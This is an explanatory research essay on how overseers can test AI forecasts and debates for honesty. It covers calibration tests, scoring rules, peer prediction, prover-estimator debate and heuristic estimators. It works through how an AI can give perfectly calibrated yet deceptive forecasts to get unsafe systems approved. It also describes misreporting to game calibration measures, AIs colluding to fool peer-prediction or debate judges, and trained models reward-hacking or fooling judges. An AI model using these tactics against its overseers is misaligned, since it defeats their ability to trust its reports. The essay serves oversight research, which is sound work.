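Suppose half of all code changes are careful work, with a 90% chance of being safe, and half are rushed work, with a 10% chance. One AI can tell which is which and reports 90% or 10% accordingly. A second AI can't, so it reports 50% every time. If the second AI were the only forecaster, its forecasts would be correct, because an even mixture of 90% and 10% chances is a 50% chance. But if 18 of 20 changes turn out the way the first AI considered more likely, the probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes multiply to 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1², which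 is nearly 1,600 times the second AI's 0.5²⁰.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain that the minimax argument fails here because it reduces the opponent's uncertainty about the true probabilities to a single overall probability, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities prevents that. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) summarizes their result that if only one of two experts knows the true process, either the test identifies that expert or the two made similar forecasts. In the second case, the tester loses little by relying on the uninformed one.

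*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) extends calibration to several experts by sorting questions according to the combination of forecasts they receive. Suppose one expert repeatedly puts the chance of rising unemployment at 40% when another puts it at 30%. The frequency in those periods cannot match both forecasts, so at least one expert will fail. An expert who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others do. An ignorant expert fails unless the true process belongs to a set that is small in a topological sense, which does not determine how likely the process is to be in that set.

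Both results assume that one of the forecasters knows the truth. Feinberg and Stewart also have a stricter test for cases where nobody does. Two ignorant forecasters can both pass it only on a topologically small set of outcome sequences, but the test can also reject forecasters who know the truth. It works only if the forecasters make their random choices independently. Two copies of the same AI could use the same random numbers and pass together. An overseer comparing AIs this way therefore needs a second AI that knows as much as the first and does not coordinate with it. AI debate also relies on a contest between two AIs, but the judge evaluates their arguments instead of their forecasting records.

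### A perfectly calibrated lie

An AI that has the answers can do more damage than one that has no information. Suppose an overseer must decide which of 1,000 software systems to put into service. The AI can identify the 700 that are safe. Each safe system in service is worth 1 to the overseer, and each unsafe one is worth −4. The overseer therefore approves every system with a forecast of at least 0.8. The AI's goal is to get as many approvals as possible.

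The AI forecasts 0.8 for the 700 safe systems and 175 of the unsafe ones, and 0 for the other 125. Of the 875 systems at 0.8, exactly 80% are safe, and none of the systems at 0 are, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The overseer approves 175 unsafe systems, whose total harm of 700 cancels out the entire benefit of the safe ones.

The guarantee from decision calibration still holds, because the overseer gains nothing whether it approves or rejects the 875 systems, and so has no reason to regret approving them. But the forecasts are worth nothing to the overseer, even though the AI knows exactly which systems are safe and honest forecasts would have gained the overseer 700.

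No calibrated forecaster could get more unsafe systems approved. At least 80% of the systems at any approved forecast value have to be safe, so there must be at least four safe systems for each unsafe one. An AI that knew only the overall rate would have to report 0.7 for every system, and the overseer would approve none of them.

A calibrated forecaster can choose which cases with different true probabilities to merge, then report their average. Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, study how an expert who must pass a calibration test can use this choice to influence a decision-maker. Economists call such problems Bayesian persuasion. When there is a single decision-maker, an overseer cannot prevent this influence by demanding full calibration instead of decision calibration. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) proves that, in this setting,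 any perfectly decision-calibrated forecaster has a fully calibrated counterpart that serves the persuader just as well.

Yingni Guo and Eran Shmaya studied a forecaster that is penalized for miscalibration instead of facing a pass-or-fail test. If the penalty is large enough, the forecaster can do as well as if it had committed in advance to its preferred calibrated strategy. Here, that strategy gets 175 unsafe systems approved, so a larger penalty for miscalibration would not make the AI honest.

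### What group tests and scoring rules can do

A group test can expose the lie if group membership is related to safety. Suppose 650 of the systems are old, of which 600 are safe, and 350 are new, of which 100 are safe. If the AI picks its 175 unsafe systems at random from all 300, about 146 of them will be new. Then only 100 of the 246 new systems with a forecast of 0.8 (41%) are safe. The overseer can use a test that returns yes when a system is new, has a forecast of 0.8 and is labeled "safe". The test returns yes at a rate of 0.1 on real labels and 0.197 on simulated ones, so its advantage is 0.097. If group membership were unrelated to safety, a random choice would usually pass.

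An AI that knows about this test can adapt by reporting 0.92 for every old system, which is the share of them that are safe. The overseer will then approve them all, including the 50 unsafe ones. For the new systems, the AI can report 0.8 for the 100 safe ones and 25 of the unsafe ones, and 0 for the rest. These forecasts are calibrated in both groups, apart from rounding, and the number of unsafe approvals falls from 175 to 75.

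The overseer now gains 700 − 75 × 4 = 400. But the overseer could have gained 400 without the AI by approving every old system and rejecting every new one. The group tests only guarantee the overseer the value of information it already had. This is consistent with the omniprediction theorem, which guarantees matching the best rule in a chosen class. To expose the remaining lie, the overseer would need groups that help separate the safe systems from the unsafe ones the AI mixed in with them.

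A proper scoring rule, by contrast, penalizes the AI for withholding information. Under Brier's rule, a forecast of 0.8 is penalized 0.04 for each of the 700 safe systems and 0.64 for each of the 175 unsafe ones. The total penalty is 140, or 0.14 per system, compared with 0 for full honesty.

| The AI's forecasts | Unsafe systems approved | Overseer's gain | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
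| 1 for safe systems, 0 for unsafe ones | 0 | 700 | 0 |
| 0.7 for every system | 0 (none approved) | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 for 875 systems, 0 for 125 | 175 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Calibrated separately for old and new systems | 75 | 400 | 0.066 |

Brier's penalty adds a calibration error to a term for how mixed the outcomes are among cases with the same forecast. For the calibrated lie, the calibration error is 0 and the other term is 0.14. Foster and Hart (2022) argue in *Calibeating* that testers should not use calibration scores to identify expertise, because a forecaster can always make those scores very small.

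The lie gains the AI 175 approvals for a total penalty of 140, or 0.8 per approval, so the scoring rule won't deter an AI that values an approval at more than 0.8. The score alone doesn't reveal the lie either, since an honest AI that was unsure about the systems could also score 0.14.

Scoring rules and calibration tests work better together. If the overseer used only the score, the AI could report 1 for the safe systems and 0.8 for all 300 unsafe ones, for a penalty of 0.64 per extra approval. A calibration test would reveal this, because none of the systems given 0.8 would be safe.

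### How calibration measures reward false reports

An AI that cares only about its calibration score may also have a reason to lie. The most common measure, *expected calibration error*, finds the gap between each forecast value and the share of cases given that forecast that turn out true, then averages these gaps, weighted by the number of cases at each value. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, discuss cases whose true probabilities are spread between 1/3 and 2/3, with no two the same. If a forecaster reports these probabilities, each value occurs only once, so the share that turns out true is either 0 or 1 and the gap is at least 1/3. A forecaster that reports 0.5 for every case has an error of only about 1/√*T* after *T* cases, although its forecasts don't show which cases are more likely to be true.

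More refined measures also have this problem. Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing all forecasts with their average never worsens a forecaster's score, whatever the outcomes, on any calibration measure known before theirs.

When outcomes arrive one at a time, a forecaster can also lie to cancel out bad luck. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) consider questions that come in threes. The first answer is a coin flip, the second is always no, and the third is always yes. Over 300 questions, a truthful forecaster reports 0.5 for the 100 coin flips. The number of yeses among them typically differs from 50 by about 4, which counts as calibration error.

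A strategic forecaster can avoid this error. If the coin flip is yes, it also reports 0.5 for the second question, whose answer it knows is no. If the flip is no, it reports 0.5 for the third question, whose answer it knows is yes. Each set of three then adds one yes and one no to the forecasts at 0.5, so the measured error is exactly zero. The forecaster gets this result by claiming to be unsure about 100 answers it knew.

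### Measures that reward the truth

Proper scoring rules make honest reporting the best strategy, but they do not measure calibration. For fair coin flips, even perfect forecasts have a Brier penalty of 0.25, regardless of the number of flips. A calibration measure should approach zero for calibrated forecasts and stay above zero for miscalibrated ones. Since 2024, researchers have looked for measures that do this without rewarding dishonest forecasts.

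Haghtalab and colleagues proposed a calibration measure that includes each question with probability 1/2, calculates the smooth calibration error on those included, and averages over all possible selections. A forecaster can no longer reliably cancel out an earlier error, because it doesn't know which questions will count together. They prove that truthful forecasts score within a constant factor of the best possible score.

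This measure does not limit the losses of people who act on the forecasts. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, prove that no measure can at once limit those losses for every decision-maker, give low errors to correct forecasts of coin flips, and make truthful reporting nearly optimal in all cases. This is partly because decisions can change abruptly when a forecast crosses a threshold, such as the overseer's 0.8. The conflict largely disappears if a little random noise affects the true probabilities. Qiao and Zhao's own measure adds up the errors of all forecasts at or below a threshold, takes the worst threshold, and averages the result over random selections of questions.

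Hartline and colleagues found a measure that is exactly truthful for forecasts submitted all at once. Their *averaged two-bin calibration error* (ATB) splits the forecasts at a threshold *q*, adds up the errors on each side and squares the two sums:

ATB = average over *q* of [(sum of *p* − *y* where *p* < *q*)² + (sum of *p* − *y* where *p* ≥ *q*)²] / *T*²

Here *p* is a forecast, *y* is its outcome and *q* is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. If the outcomes are independent, the expected ATB has two parts. The first is the ATB the forecasts would have if the true probabilities replaced the outcomes. This part is zero for truthful forecasts. The second comes from the randomness of the outcomes, and the forecaster can't affect it.

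But even this measure barely penalizes the lie about the 1,000 systems. If an auditor draws 100 of the systems independently at random, honest forecasts have an expected ATB of 0 and the lie has an expected ATB of 0.14/100 = 0.0014. The difference shrinks as the sample grows. Any measure that approaches zero for all calibrated forecasters has this limitation, since the lying AI is calibrated. The Brier score penalizes the lie by an average of 0.14 at any sample size.

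When the forecaster sees each outcome before its next forecast, exact truthfulness is impossible. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with coin flips followed by the same number of events that are certain to happen. Suppose there are ten of each, and all ten flips come out no, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. A truthful forecaster would look badly calibrated, because none of the events it gave a probability of 0.5 happened. If it kept reporting 0.5 for the certain events, it would look perfectly calibrated, because half of the twenty events happened. This example assumes that the measure ignores the order of the questions, but the full proof doesn't.

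Such opportunities to gain by lying can be so rare that they hardly matter. Gokul and colleagues take an existing measure, subtract an allowance for sampling error and add a small multiple of Brier's penalty. Under the resulting measure, the most a forecaster can gain by lying, relative to its score, shrinks almost exponentially as the number of questions grows. An overseer can therefore measure calibration without giving an AI much reason to distort its forecasts to improve its score. An AI with another goal, such as getting approvals, still has reasons to lie.

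### Rewarding honesty without labels

All of these measures require outcome labels. Peer prediction is instead meant to reward honest answers by comparing what several people or AI systems report. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses it to evaluate and train language models.

In a talk on this work, Qiu and colleagues explained the basic idea with a puzzle. How many times does a circle of radius 1 rotate when it rolls once around a circle of radius 3? The correct answer is 4, though 3 seems obvious. Someone who understands the puzzle can predict that others will say 3, but people who say 3 are unlikely to predict that others will say 4. An observer who doesn't know the answer can therefore learn who understands the puzzle by checking who can predict other people's answers.

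This works only if everyone answers honestly. Rewarding AIs for predicting others and for being hard to predict doesn't ensure honesty, because an AI could predict the others honestly and answer the question itself at random. Qiu and colleagues instead propose that a third model use one AI's answer to predict another's, with the first AI's reward depending on how accurate the prediction is.

For example, suppose two AIs review the same code change, both notice a flaw in the login procedure, and the second AI reports it. A third model estimates the probability of the second AI's report given what the first AI said. That probability might be 0.6 if the first AI also reports the flaw, but only 0.02 if it claims that the code is fine. In a simplified version of the method, this probability is the first AI's reward, so it does better by telling the truth. The third model also needs an incentive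 to be honest, and Qiu and colleagues suggest rewarding it for accurate predictions.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* proves that the method penalizes an AI that deceives on its own, and supports this with experiments. But the theory relies on strong assumptions, including that all participants start from the same beliefs and update them perfectly. The reward also gives an AI no reason to report something that only it knows, because the report would not help anyone predict the other AIs' answers. In the example with 1,000 systems, if no other model can tell which systems are unsafe, the AI gains nothing by revealing them.

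The theorems don't cover collusion either. If several AIs all want approvals, they could agree to call the same 175 unsafe systems safe, and their answers would predict each other perfectly. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large, varied group of models, and perhaps people, to make collusion harder and reduce the chance that only one participant knows a fact. They call these remedies heuristics and say they are not satisfied with them.

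## How do these guarantees work inside AI debate?

In AI debate, two AI systems argue about a question in front of a weaker judge, and developers train them using the judge's verdicts as rewards. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the idea in 2018. A later version, prover-estimator debate, relies on outcome indistinguishability, the guarantee that no allowed test can distinguish real outcomes from outcomes drawn from the forecasts. One AI, the *prover*, defends its answer by splitting it into subclaims, and the other, the *estimator*, assigns them probabilities. A dishonest prover can expect to gain almost nothing, because there is always an estimator whose probabilities pass every test the prover could run.

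In the earlier examples, an engineer tested the forecasts of a possibly dishonest AI. In debate, the possibly dishonest AI is the prover, which does the testing, and the estimator's forecasts are the defense against it. The theorem still protects a forecaster from a tester with limited computing power, but now the overseer wants the forecaster to pass the tests.

### Debates that follow one path

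*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates ordinary recursive debate with a large code change. One AI submits the change, and a second AI says that one of its functions returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first AI traces the function step by step. The second attacks a step that calls a software library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge now has to check only a version number instead of understanding the whole change.

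If each claim rests on nine subclaims and the debate goes down five levels, the full argument has 9⁵ = 59,049 claims at the bottom, but the judge looks at only one. The 2018 proposal assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, so the critic could always find a false subclaim if there was one.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a way to drop this assumption. The first AI writes out its entire argument in steps that a person can judge, the second points to one faulty step, and the judge checks that step. But an AI may have learned shortcuts from its training data that give it the answer quickly, while an argument that a person could follow would be too long to write down.

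### Errors that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano report on recursive debates in which people argued about physics problems before human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. An *obfuscated argument* is one that both debaters know contains an error, but neither can efficiently find it.

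For example, suppose *x* is the product of two very large primes, and the question is whether *x* is prime. Quick tests can show that a number has factors without finding them, so both debaters know that the answer is no. The dishonest debater says that *x* is prime, divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of *x* into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. To pick out the false claim at every level of the debate, the honest debater would have to factor *x*, which would take impractically long with any published method.

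Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this kind. But they also give a general recipe for defending a false claim *F*. The debater picks a statement *A* that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these assertions is false, the second if *A* is true and the first if *A* is false. The debater then defends each assertion in a similar way, using a new statement each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, exactly one of which is false, and nobody can do better than guess which.

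A debate can look much the same to a judge whichever side is honest, because one debater says the argument is probably sound, the other says it probably contains an error somewhere, and nearly every step the judge checks is correct. In the physics debates, two honest arguments were less than half written out after about 30 claims each. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater.

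### The prover-estimator protocol

Prover-estimator debate lets the second AI say "one of these is wrong, but I don't know which" by giving probabilities. The prover then has to find fault with the probabilities. With *d* levels and *q* subclaims per claim, the debate goes as follows:

1. The prover says whether the main claim is true or false, and the estimator gives a probability that it is true. The protocol draws "true" or "false" at random with that probability, and the prover gets a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
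2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination from these probabilities. An agreed rule, such as "the claim holds if most of its subclaims do", turns the combination into a verdict of 1 (true) or 0 (false). If the prover said "too low", it gains the verdict minus the earlier probability. If it said "too high", it gains the earlier probability minus the verdict. If it said "about right", it gains nothing.
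5. The prover picks one subclaim to debate next. The debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim and its probability.
6. At the bottom level, the judge decides whether the claim is true. The prover again gains or loses the difference between the answer and the estimator's probability, depending on whether it predicted the direction correctly.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Each round counts ρ times as much as the one before, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to small errors. The initial reward has weight 1/ρ^(*d*+1) and the judge's decision has weight 1. At the bottom level, a copy of the prover that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence for the judge, so the prover can't adapt its evidence to the path the debate took.

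### Why a dishonest prover gains nothing

A prover might argue that *x* is prime because none of the ten ranges contains a factor. The estimator runs a quick test, finds that *x* is not prime, and assigns the main claim a probability of 0. The prover said "true", so its initial reward is 0. The estimator then treats exactly one subclaim as false, with each equally likely to be the false one, and so assigns each subclaim a probability of 0.9. The main claim holds only if all ten subclaims do, so its probability is still 0 and the prover gains nothing from the comparison.

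Next, the prover picks a range. It cannot tell which range contains the factor, so its choice has a 10% chance of being the false subclaim. If it says that 0.9 is too high, it gains 0.9 with probability 0.1 and loses 0.1 with probability 0.9, so its expected gain is zero. Saying that 0.9 is too low also has an expected gain of zero. If the prover divides the range into ten smaller ones, the estimator can assign each a probability of 0.99, and the prover is no better off.

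The estimator has to give probabilities for combinations of subclaims. If it treated the ten subclaims as independent, with a 0.9 chance each, all ten would hold with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. That is inconsistent with its answer of 0 for the main claim, and the prover could exploit the difference by saying "too low" in advance.

In the general proof, the tests consist of the prover's own choices. A test can run the prover to see which subclaim it picks and whether it calls the probability too high or too low, and then look at whether that subclaim is true. The test's advantage equals the average error that the prover has found, in the direction it predicted. An estimator that passes all such tests within δ therefore leaves the prover with at most about δ to gain from its errors at each level. Over the whole debate these gains add up to at most (2*d* + 1) × δ. If this total is η and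 the prover gives the right main answer on a fraction *P* of questions, its average reward is at most

*P*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η.

A prover that always lies can therefore expect no more than η, even if its subclaims are too hard for anyone to settle. This part of the theorem is called soundness.

The paper shows that such an estimator exists by adjusting the probabilities of whole combinations, using a method similar to the repair algorithm for outcome indistinguishability. The number of adjustments is again limited, so the estimator needs only a limited amount of computation beyond what the prover uses. But it has to be able to run the prover and is built for one particular prover.

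### Why an honest prover can win

The protocol must also reward an honest prover for a sound argument, a property called completeness. This requires *stability*, which limits how much small errors about the subclaims can affect the verdict. Suppose someone replaces the correct answers to the subclaims with random ones, in such a way that each answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

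Pr[the verdict is wrong] ≤ ρ × ε.

If all *q* subclaims must hold, ρ equals *q*. Someone can make one answer, chosen at random, wrong. Each answer is then wrong with probability only 1/*q*, but the verdict is always wrong. A majority vote is more robust. If six of nine subclaims are true, reversing the verdict takes two errors among those six. Choosing the two at random makes each of the six wrong with probability 1/3, so ρ is 3. If only five of the nine are true, one error is enough and ρ is 5.

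The July 2026 revision of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* introduced this definition to correct an error in the main theorem of the 2025 version. The definition limits the *marginal* probability of each error, meaning the probability that one answer is wrong regardless of the others. The new protocol also passes only the chosen subclaim's marginal probability to the next level, so that is the number the prover can hold the estimator to. In the 2025 protocol, the estimator could make each probability depend on whether the earlier subclaims were true.

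A one-level debate shows why the estimator doesn't benefit from lying. Suppose a code change is safe if most of nine properties hold, and six do. With ρ = 3, the weights are 1/9 for the initial answer, 1/3 for the comparison and 1 for the judge's decision. An honest prover says the change is safe. If the estimator agrees and is right about everything else, the prover gets 1/9, or about 0.11.

Now suppose that the estimator gives the change a probability of only 0.1. The prover's expected initial reward falls to about 0.01, and it says "too low". The estimator can then do one of two things:

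- It can tell the truth about the nine properties. The verdict becomes 1, and the prover gains 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3.
- It can stay consistent by claiming that there is a 90% chance that two of the six true properties are false. This lowers each of the six to 0.7. The prover picks one of them, says "too low" and gains 0.3 when the judge confirms it.

Either way, the prover ends up with about 0.31, so the estimator loses 0.2 by lying. In longer debates, the estimator can spread an error over many subclaims, but stability means the error shrinks by a factor of at most ρ per level. The weights grow by the same factor, so hiding the error at one level only postpones the loss.

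An honest prover can therefore expect at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), however much computing power the estimator has. This guarantee requires the prover to know the answer to every subclaim that could come up and to have a stable argument, but soundness requires neither.

With five levels and majority votes like the one above, the new protocol gives a difference in expected reward between an honest prover and one that always lies of 1/3⁶ = 1/729, minus η. In an ordinary recursive debate where the critic can only guess which subclaim is false, the difference is 1/9⁵ = 1/59,049. But if all nine subclaims must hold at every level, ρ is 9 and the new protocol gives 1/9⁶ = 1/531,441, which is no improvement over ordinary debate.

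A second theorem describes the result of successful training, modeled as a prover committing to a strategy and an estimator then responding to it nearly as well as possible. If, on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of questions, the prover can find a stable argument made of claims it can answer, then its best strategy gives correct answers on more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions. This condition is demanding, because a guarantee of 95% accuracy with ρ = 3 and five levels allows the prover to lack such an argument on at most one question in 72,900.

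### What the estimator costs

The theorem allows the estimator to be very large. Its size is at most a constant times

*q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*²/η²,

where *n* is the length of a claim in bits and each unit of size may include a call to the prover. With nine subclaims, there are 2⁹ = 512 combinations of true and false. This number enters the formula three times, because it affects how many adjustments the construction makes, how much work each one takes and how many probabilities the estimator has to report. The factor *q* × 2^(3*q*) alone is about 1.2 billion.

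The other factors make this worse. For 95% accuracy in the five-level example, η has to be 1/72,900, and the formula comes to about 1.6 × 10²⁰ times *n*, before counting the constant. Writing out all 59,049 claims at the bottom of the argument would take far less work. Adding levels doesn't help, because each one multiplies 1/η² by ρ², which is 9, and also multiplies the number of claims at the bottom by 9. By this formula, the protocol saves work only if ρ² is less than *q*, and then only in very deep debates.

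These figures are calculated from an upper limit, and a trained estimator might do well with far less. But the proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists, not how to train one, so developers would have to hope that training finds it. Every adjustment in the construction depends on the true answers to the subclaims, which would take exponential computing power to obtain. Developers use debate because they lack those answers, unlike an engineer who can correct forecasts using a record of past outcomes.

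### Does this solve the original problem?

Beth Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments with Christiano, doubted that it does. In comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving's post introducing the protocol, she praised the technical work but called the paper's title a bit misleading. She had always considered obfuscation a problem of completeness. A judge can avoid accepting false claims by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She and Christiano wanted a way to tell those arguments from honest ones that are equally long and fragile.

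For example, if all nine steps of a proof are correct but the estimator claims that one is wrong, it can give each step a probability of 8/9 and be off by only 1/9 on each. An honest prover gains very little from correcting such a small error, and over five levels the error can shrink to 1/59,049. Barnes noted that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be right.

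Irving agreed with her overall assessment. Jacob Pfau, who has also worked on debate, suggested that the result should matter more to people who hadn't realized that obfuscation was only a problem for completeness. Pfau and Barnes both wanted to know how often stable arguments exist in practice. One question Pfau proposed was whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with only the debaters able to see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct. The honest debater would then have to argue about which proof is more natural, and it is unclear what independent evidence could settle that.

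Brown-Cohen and Irving address fragile arguments by supporting each claim with many independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. This can make an argument stable, but the result's safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol doesn't check. For example, nine test results in favor of a code change are worth little more than one if all nine tests ran on the same faulty copy of the payment system.

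Another commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. In the factoring example, the prover might have created *x* by multiplying two primes that it chose. It would then know which range contains the smaller one, and would gain 0.9 by calling that range's probability too high. Irving replied that the theory assumes both AIs have the same knowledge and similar computing power, as two copies of one model would. Developers could also let the estimator see the prover's reasoning or the information the prover used. Irving said the guarantee fails if the prover is a stronger or very different model, and that any such result needs some version of the condition that "B knows what A knows", where A is the prover and B the estimator.

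That condition means the estimator has to be about as capable as the AI under suspicion, and may be a copy of it. An overseer therefore cannot simply use a trusted but weaker model as the estimator against a stronger prover.

### The same result without probabilities

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, without probability estimates or outcome indistinguishability. The prover splits its claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. The second AI calculates how sensitive the verdict is to errors in these answers. If the sensitivity is above ρ, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise, the second AI picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each subclaim matters, and the debate continues from there. At the bottom level, the prover wins if the judge agrees with its answer.

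Suppose the prover says that six of nine subclaims are true, so the main claim holds by majority. If the main claim is false, at least two of those six are false, so picking one of the six at random finds a false subclaim with probability at least 1/3. Over five levels, the second AI catches a false main claim with probability at least 1/3⁵ = 1/243. About 730 repeated debates are enough to catch it with 95% probability.

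Li and colleagues' guarantee is also stronger because it holds for each question, whereas the older one holds only on average over many. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, so the second AI doesn't have to adapt to a particular prover. It also doesn't need to know whether any subclaim is true, but it does have to understand how the verdict depends on the subclaims. In the majority example, an ordinary program could do this, so the overseer would not need a second AI as knowledgeable as the prover.

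Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. For an argument with sensitivity of at least ρ at every step, a checker that reaches the right verdict at least 95% of the time needs at least 0.9 × ρ^*d* answers from the judge. In the five-level example, the minimum is 219 answers. The limit applies even if an honest assistant helps the judge and both can see the entire argument. If all nine subclaims must hold at each level, the minimum rises to about 53,000, which is nearly all the claims at the bottom.

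The probabilities in prover-estimator debate therefore don't extend the range of questions debate can settle. They show that a forecaster can defend itself against an obfuscated argument without finding the error, but random checks achieve the same result with a much lower proven bound on the resources needed. Both protocols reject sound arguments that are too fragile and assume the judge's answers are correct.

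### Attempts to train debaters

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that most theory analyzes the game between the debaters and ignores that debate is a way of training them. They treat the training as a learning problem and find cases where the best way to learn from a judge is not an adversarial debate.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train prover-estimator debaters. Both roles started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice dataset about passages that are often several thousand words long. Larger commercial models acted as the judge. After each round of debates, Guan and Hou trained the estimator to reduce its Brier penalty on subclaims the judge had labeled. They updated the prover after every fifth round, rewarding it for exposing errors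 in the estimates and for reaching correct answers.

Neither AI clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6. The prover barely changed from the original model, and its average reward was mostly negative. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, with rewards close to zero and Brier penalties that kept fluctuating. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 even though it could see the passage.

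Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's incentives don't carry over to the way language models learn, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. Their experiment is too limited to establish this. Training in the main experiment ran for at most 100 rounds, so the prover received about 20 updates. The debates were shallow, the judge's labels were noisy, and the models struggled to split a claim into relevant parts. The estimator also learned from labels for the subclaims, which the protocol is supposed to make unnecessary. Guan and Hou acknowledge that they included no deliberately obfuscated arguments, so the experiment didn't test the protocol's main purpose.

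A larger experiment at Google DeepMind got better results with a simpler kind of debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. One copy wrote a solution, another criticized it, and a weaker model judged whether the final answer was correct. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results. When they trained the model without a critic, it learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell.

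With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider how long accuracy lasted more important than the higher peak, because developers without true answers can't know when to stop training.

The critic learned to fool the judge too. In early runs its criticisms kept getting longer, and it won almost every debate whether or not the solution was correct, so the researchers had to limit it to 150 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report, in a post of the same title, that the critic still used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". They accept some dishonesty from the critic because developers would keep only the AI that writes the solutions, but they worry that the word limit could also prevent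 the critic from explaining subtle errors.

This experiment didn't use probability estimates or recursion, so it supports debate as a training method but doesn't test the theorem about estimators. It also started with a model that the researchers had little reason to suspect was working against them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that debate gives an accurate signal only if both AIs try as hard as they can to win, and that two AIs that were already misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge.

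## Can the same idea discipline estimates of mathematical quantities?

Some numbers that matter for oversight have an exact mathematical definition but no record of outcomes. One is the fraction of all possible inputs on which a neural network fails. The network's weights determine this number, but it can be hard to estimate. If the network fails on one input in a trillion, running it on a million inputs will probably show no failures. A formal proof of the failure rate may be too long for anyone to find, so an overseer may have neither a proof nor the recorded outcomes that calibration tests need.

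The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wants to estimate such numbers from arguments that fall short of proof. In 2024 its researchers tried to define a good estimate using multiaccuracy, but concluded that it was probably the wrong tool.

### Best guesses from incomplete arguments

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) introduces the *heuristic estimator*, a hypothetical program that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess at the expression's value. Unlike a proof checker, which needs a complete proof before it can return a verdict, a heuristic estimator always gives an answer and revises it when it receives more arguments. It doesn't have to generate the arguments itself.

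When no argument connects two quantities, the estimator should treat them as unrelated and estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages. Mathematicians often use this *presumption of independence*. For example, about one in 21 numbers near a billion is prime. If "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold for about one *x* in 430. Known corrections raise this estimate by about 30%. The same reasoning gives one in 430 for *x* and *x* + 1, which is badly wrong because one of the two is always even. Once someone points this out, the estimate should drop to zero.

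Christiano, Neyman and Xu write that the estimates "need not be calibrated", because a new argument can overturn even a confident estimate. They require coherence instead. For example, the estimate of a sum must equal the sum of the estimates, and the estimate of a quantity can't be negative if an argument proves that the quantity is at least zero. They list six such properties and knew of no estimator that had them all.

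### Errors the estimator cannot predict

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) adds the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Its example is the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, which averages 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, which is the exact answer.

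Before it sees the first proof, the estimator should expect its next estimate to be 90 on average. If it expected 91, it should already say 91. Let G(*Y* | Π) be the estimate of *Y* given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be some of those arguments. *Iterated estimation* requires

G(G(*Y* | Π) | Π′) = G(*Y* | Π′).

*Error orthogonality* also covers patterns that involve other quantities. For any *X*, and any two sets Π₁ and Π₂ taken from Π, it requires

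G((*Y* − G(*Y* | Π)) × G(*X* | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

The error in the estimate of *Y* must look uncorrelated with every estimate the same arguments already supported. If it looked correlated with one of these, say the estimate of *X*, the estimator could improve its estimate of *Y* by adding a multiple of its estimate of *X*.

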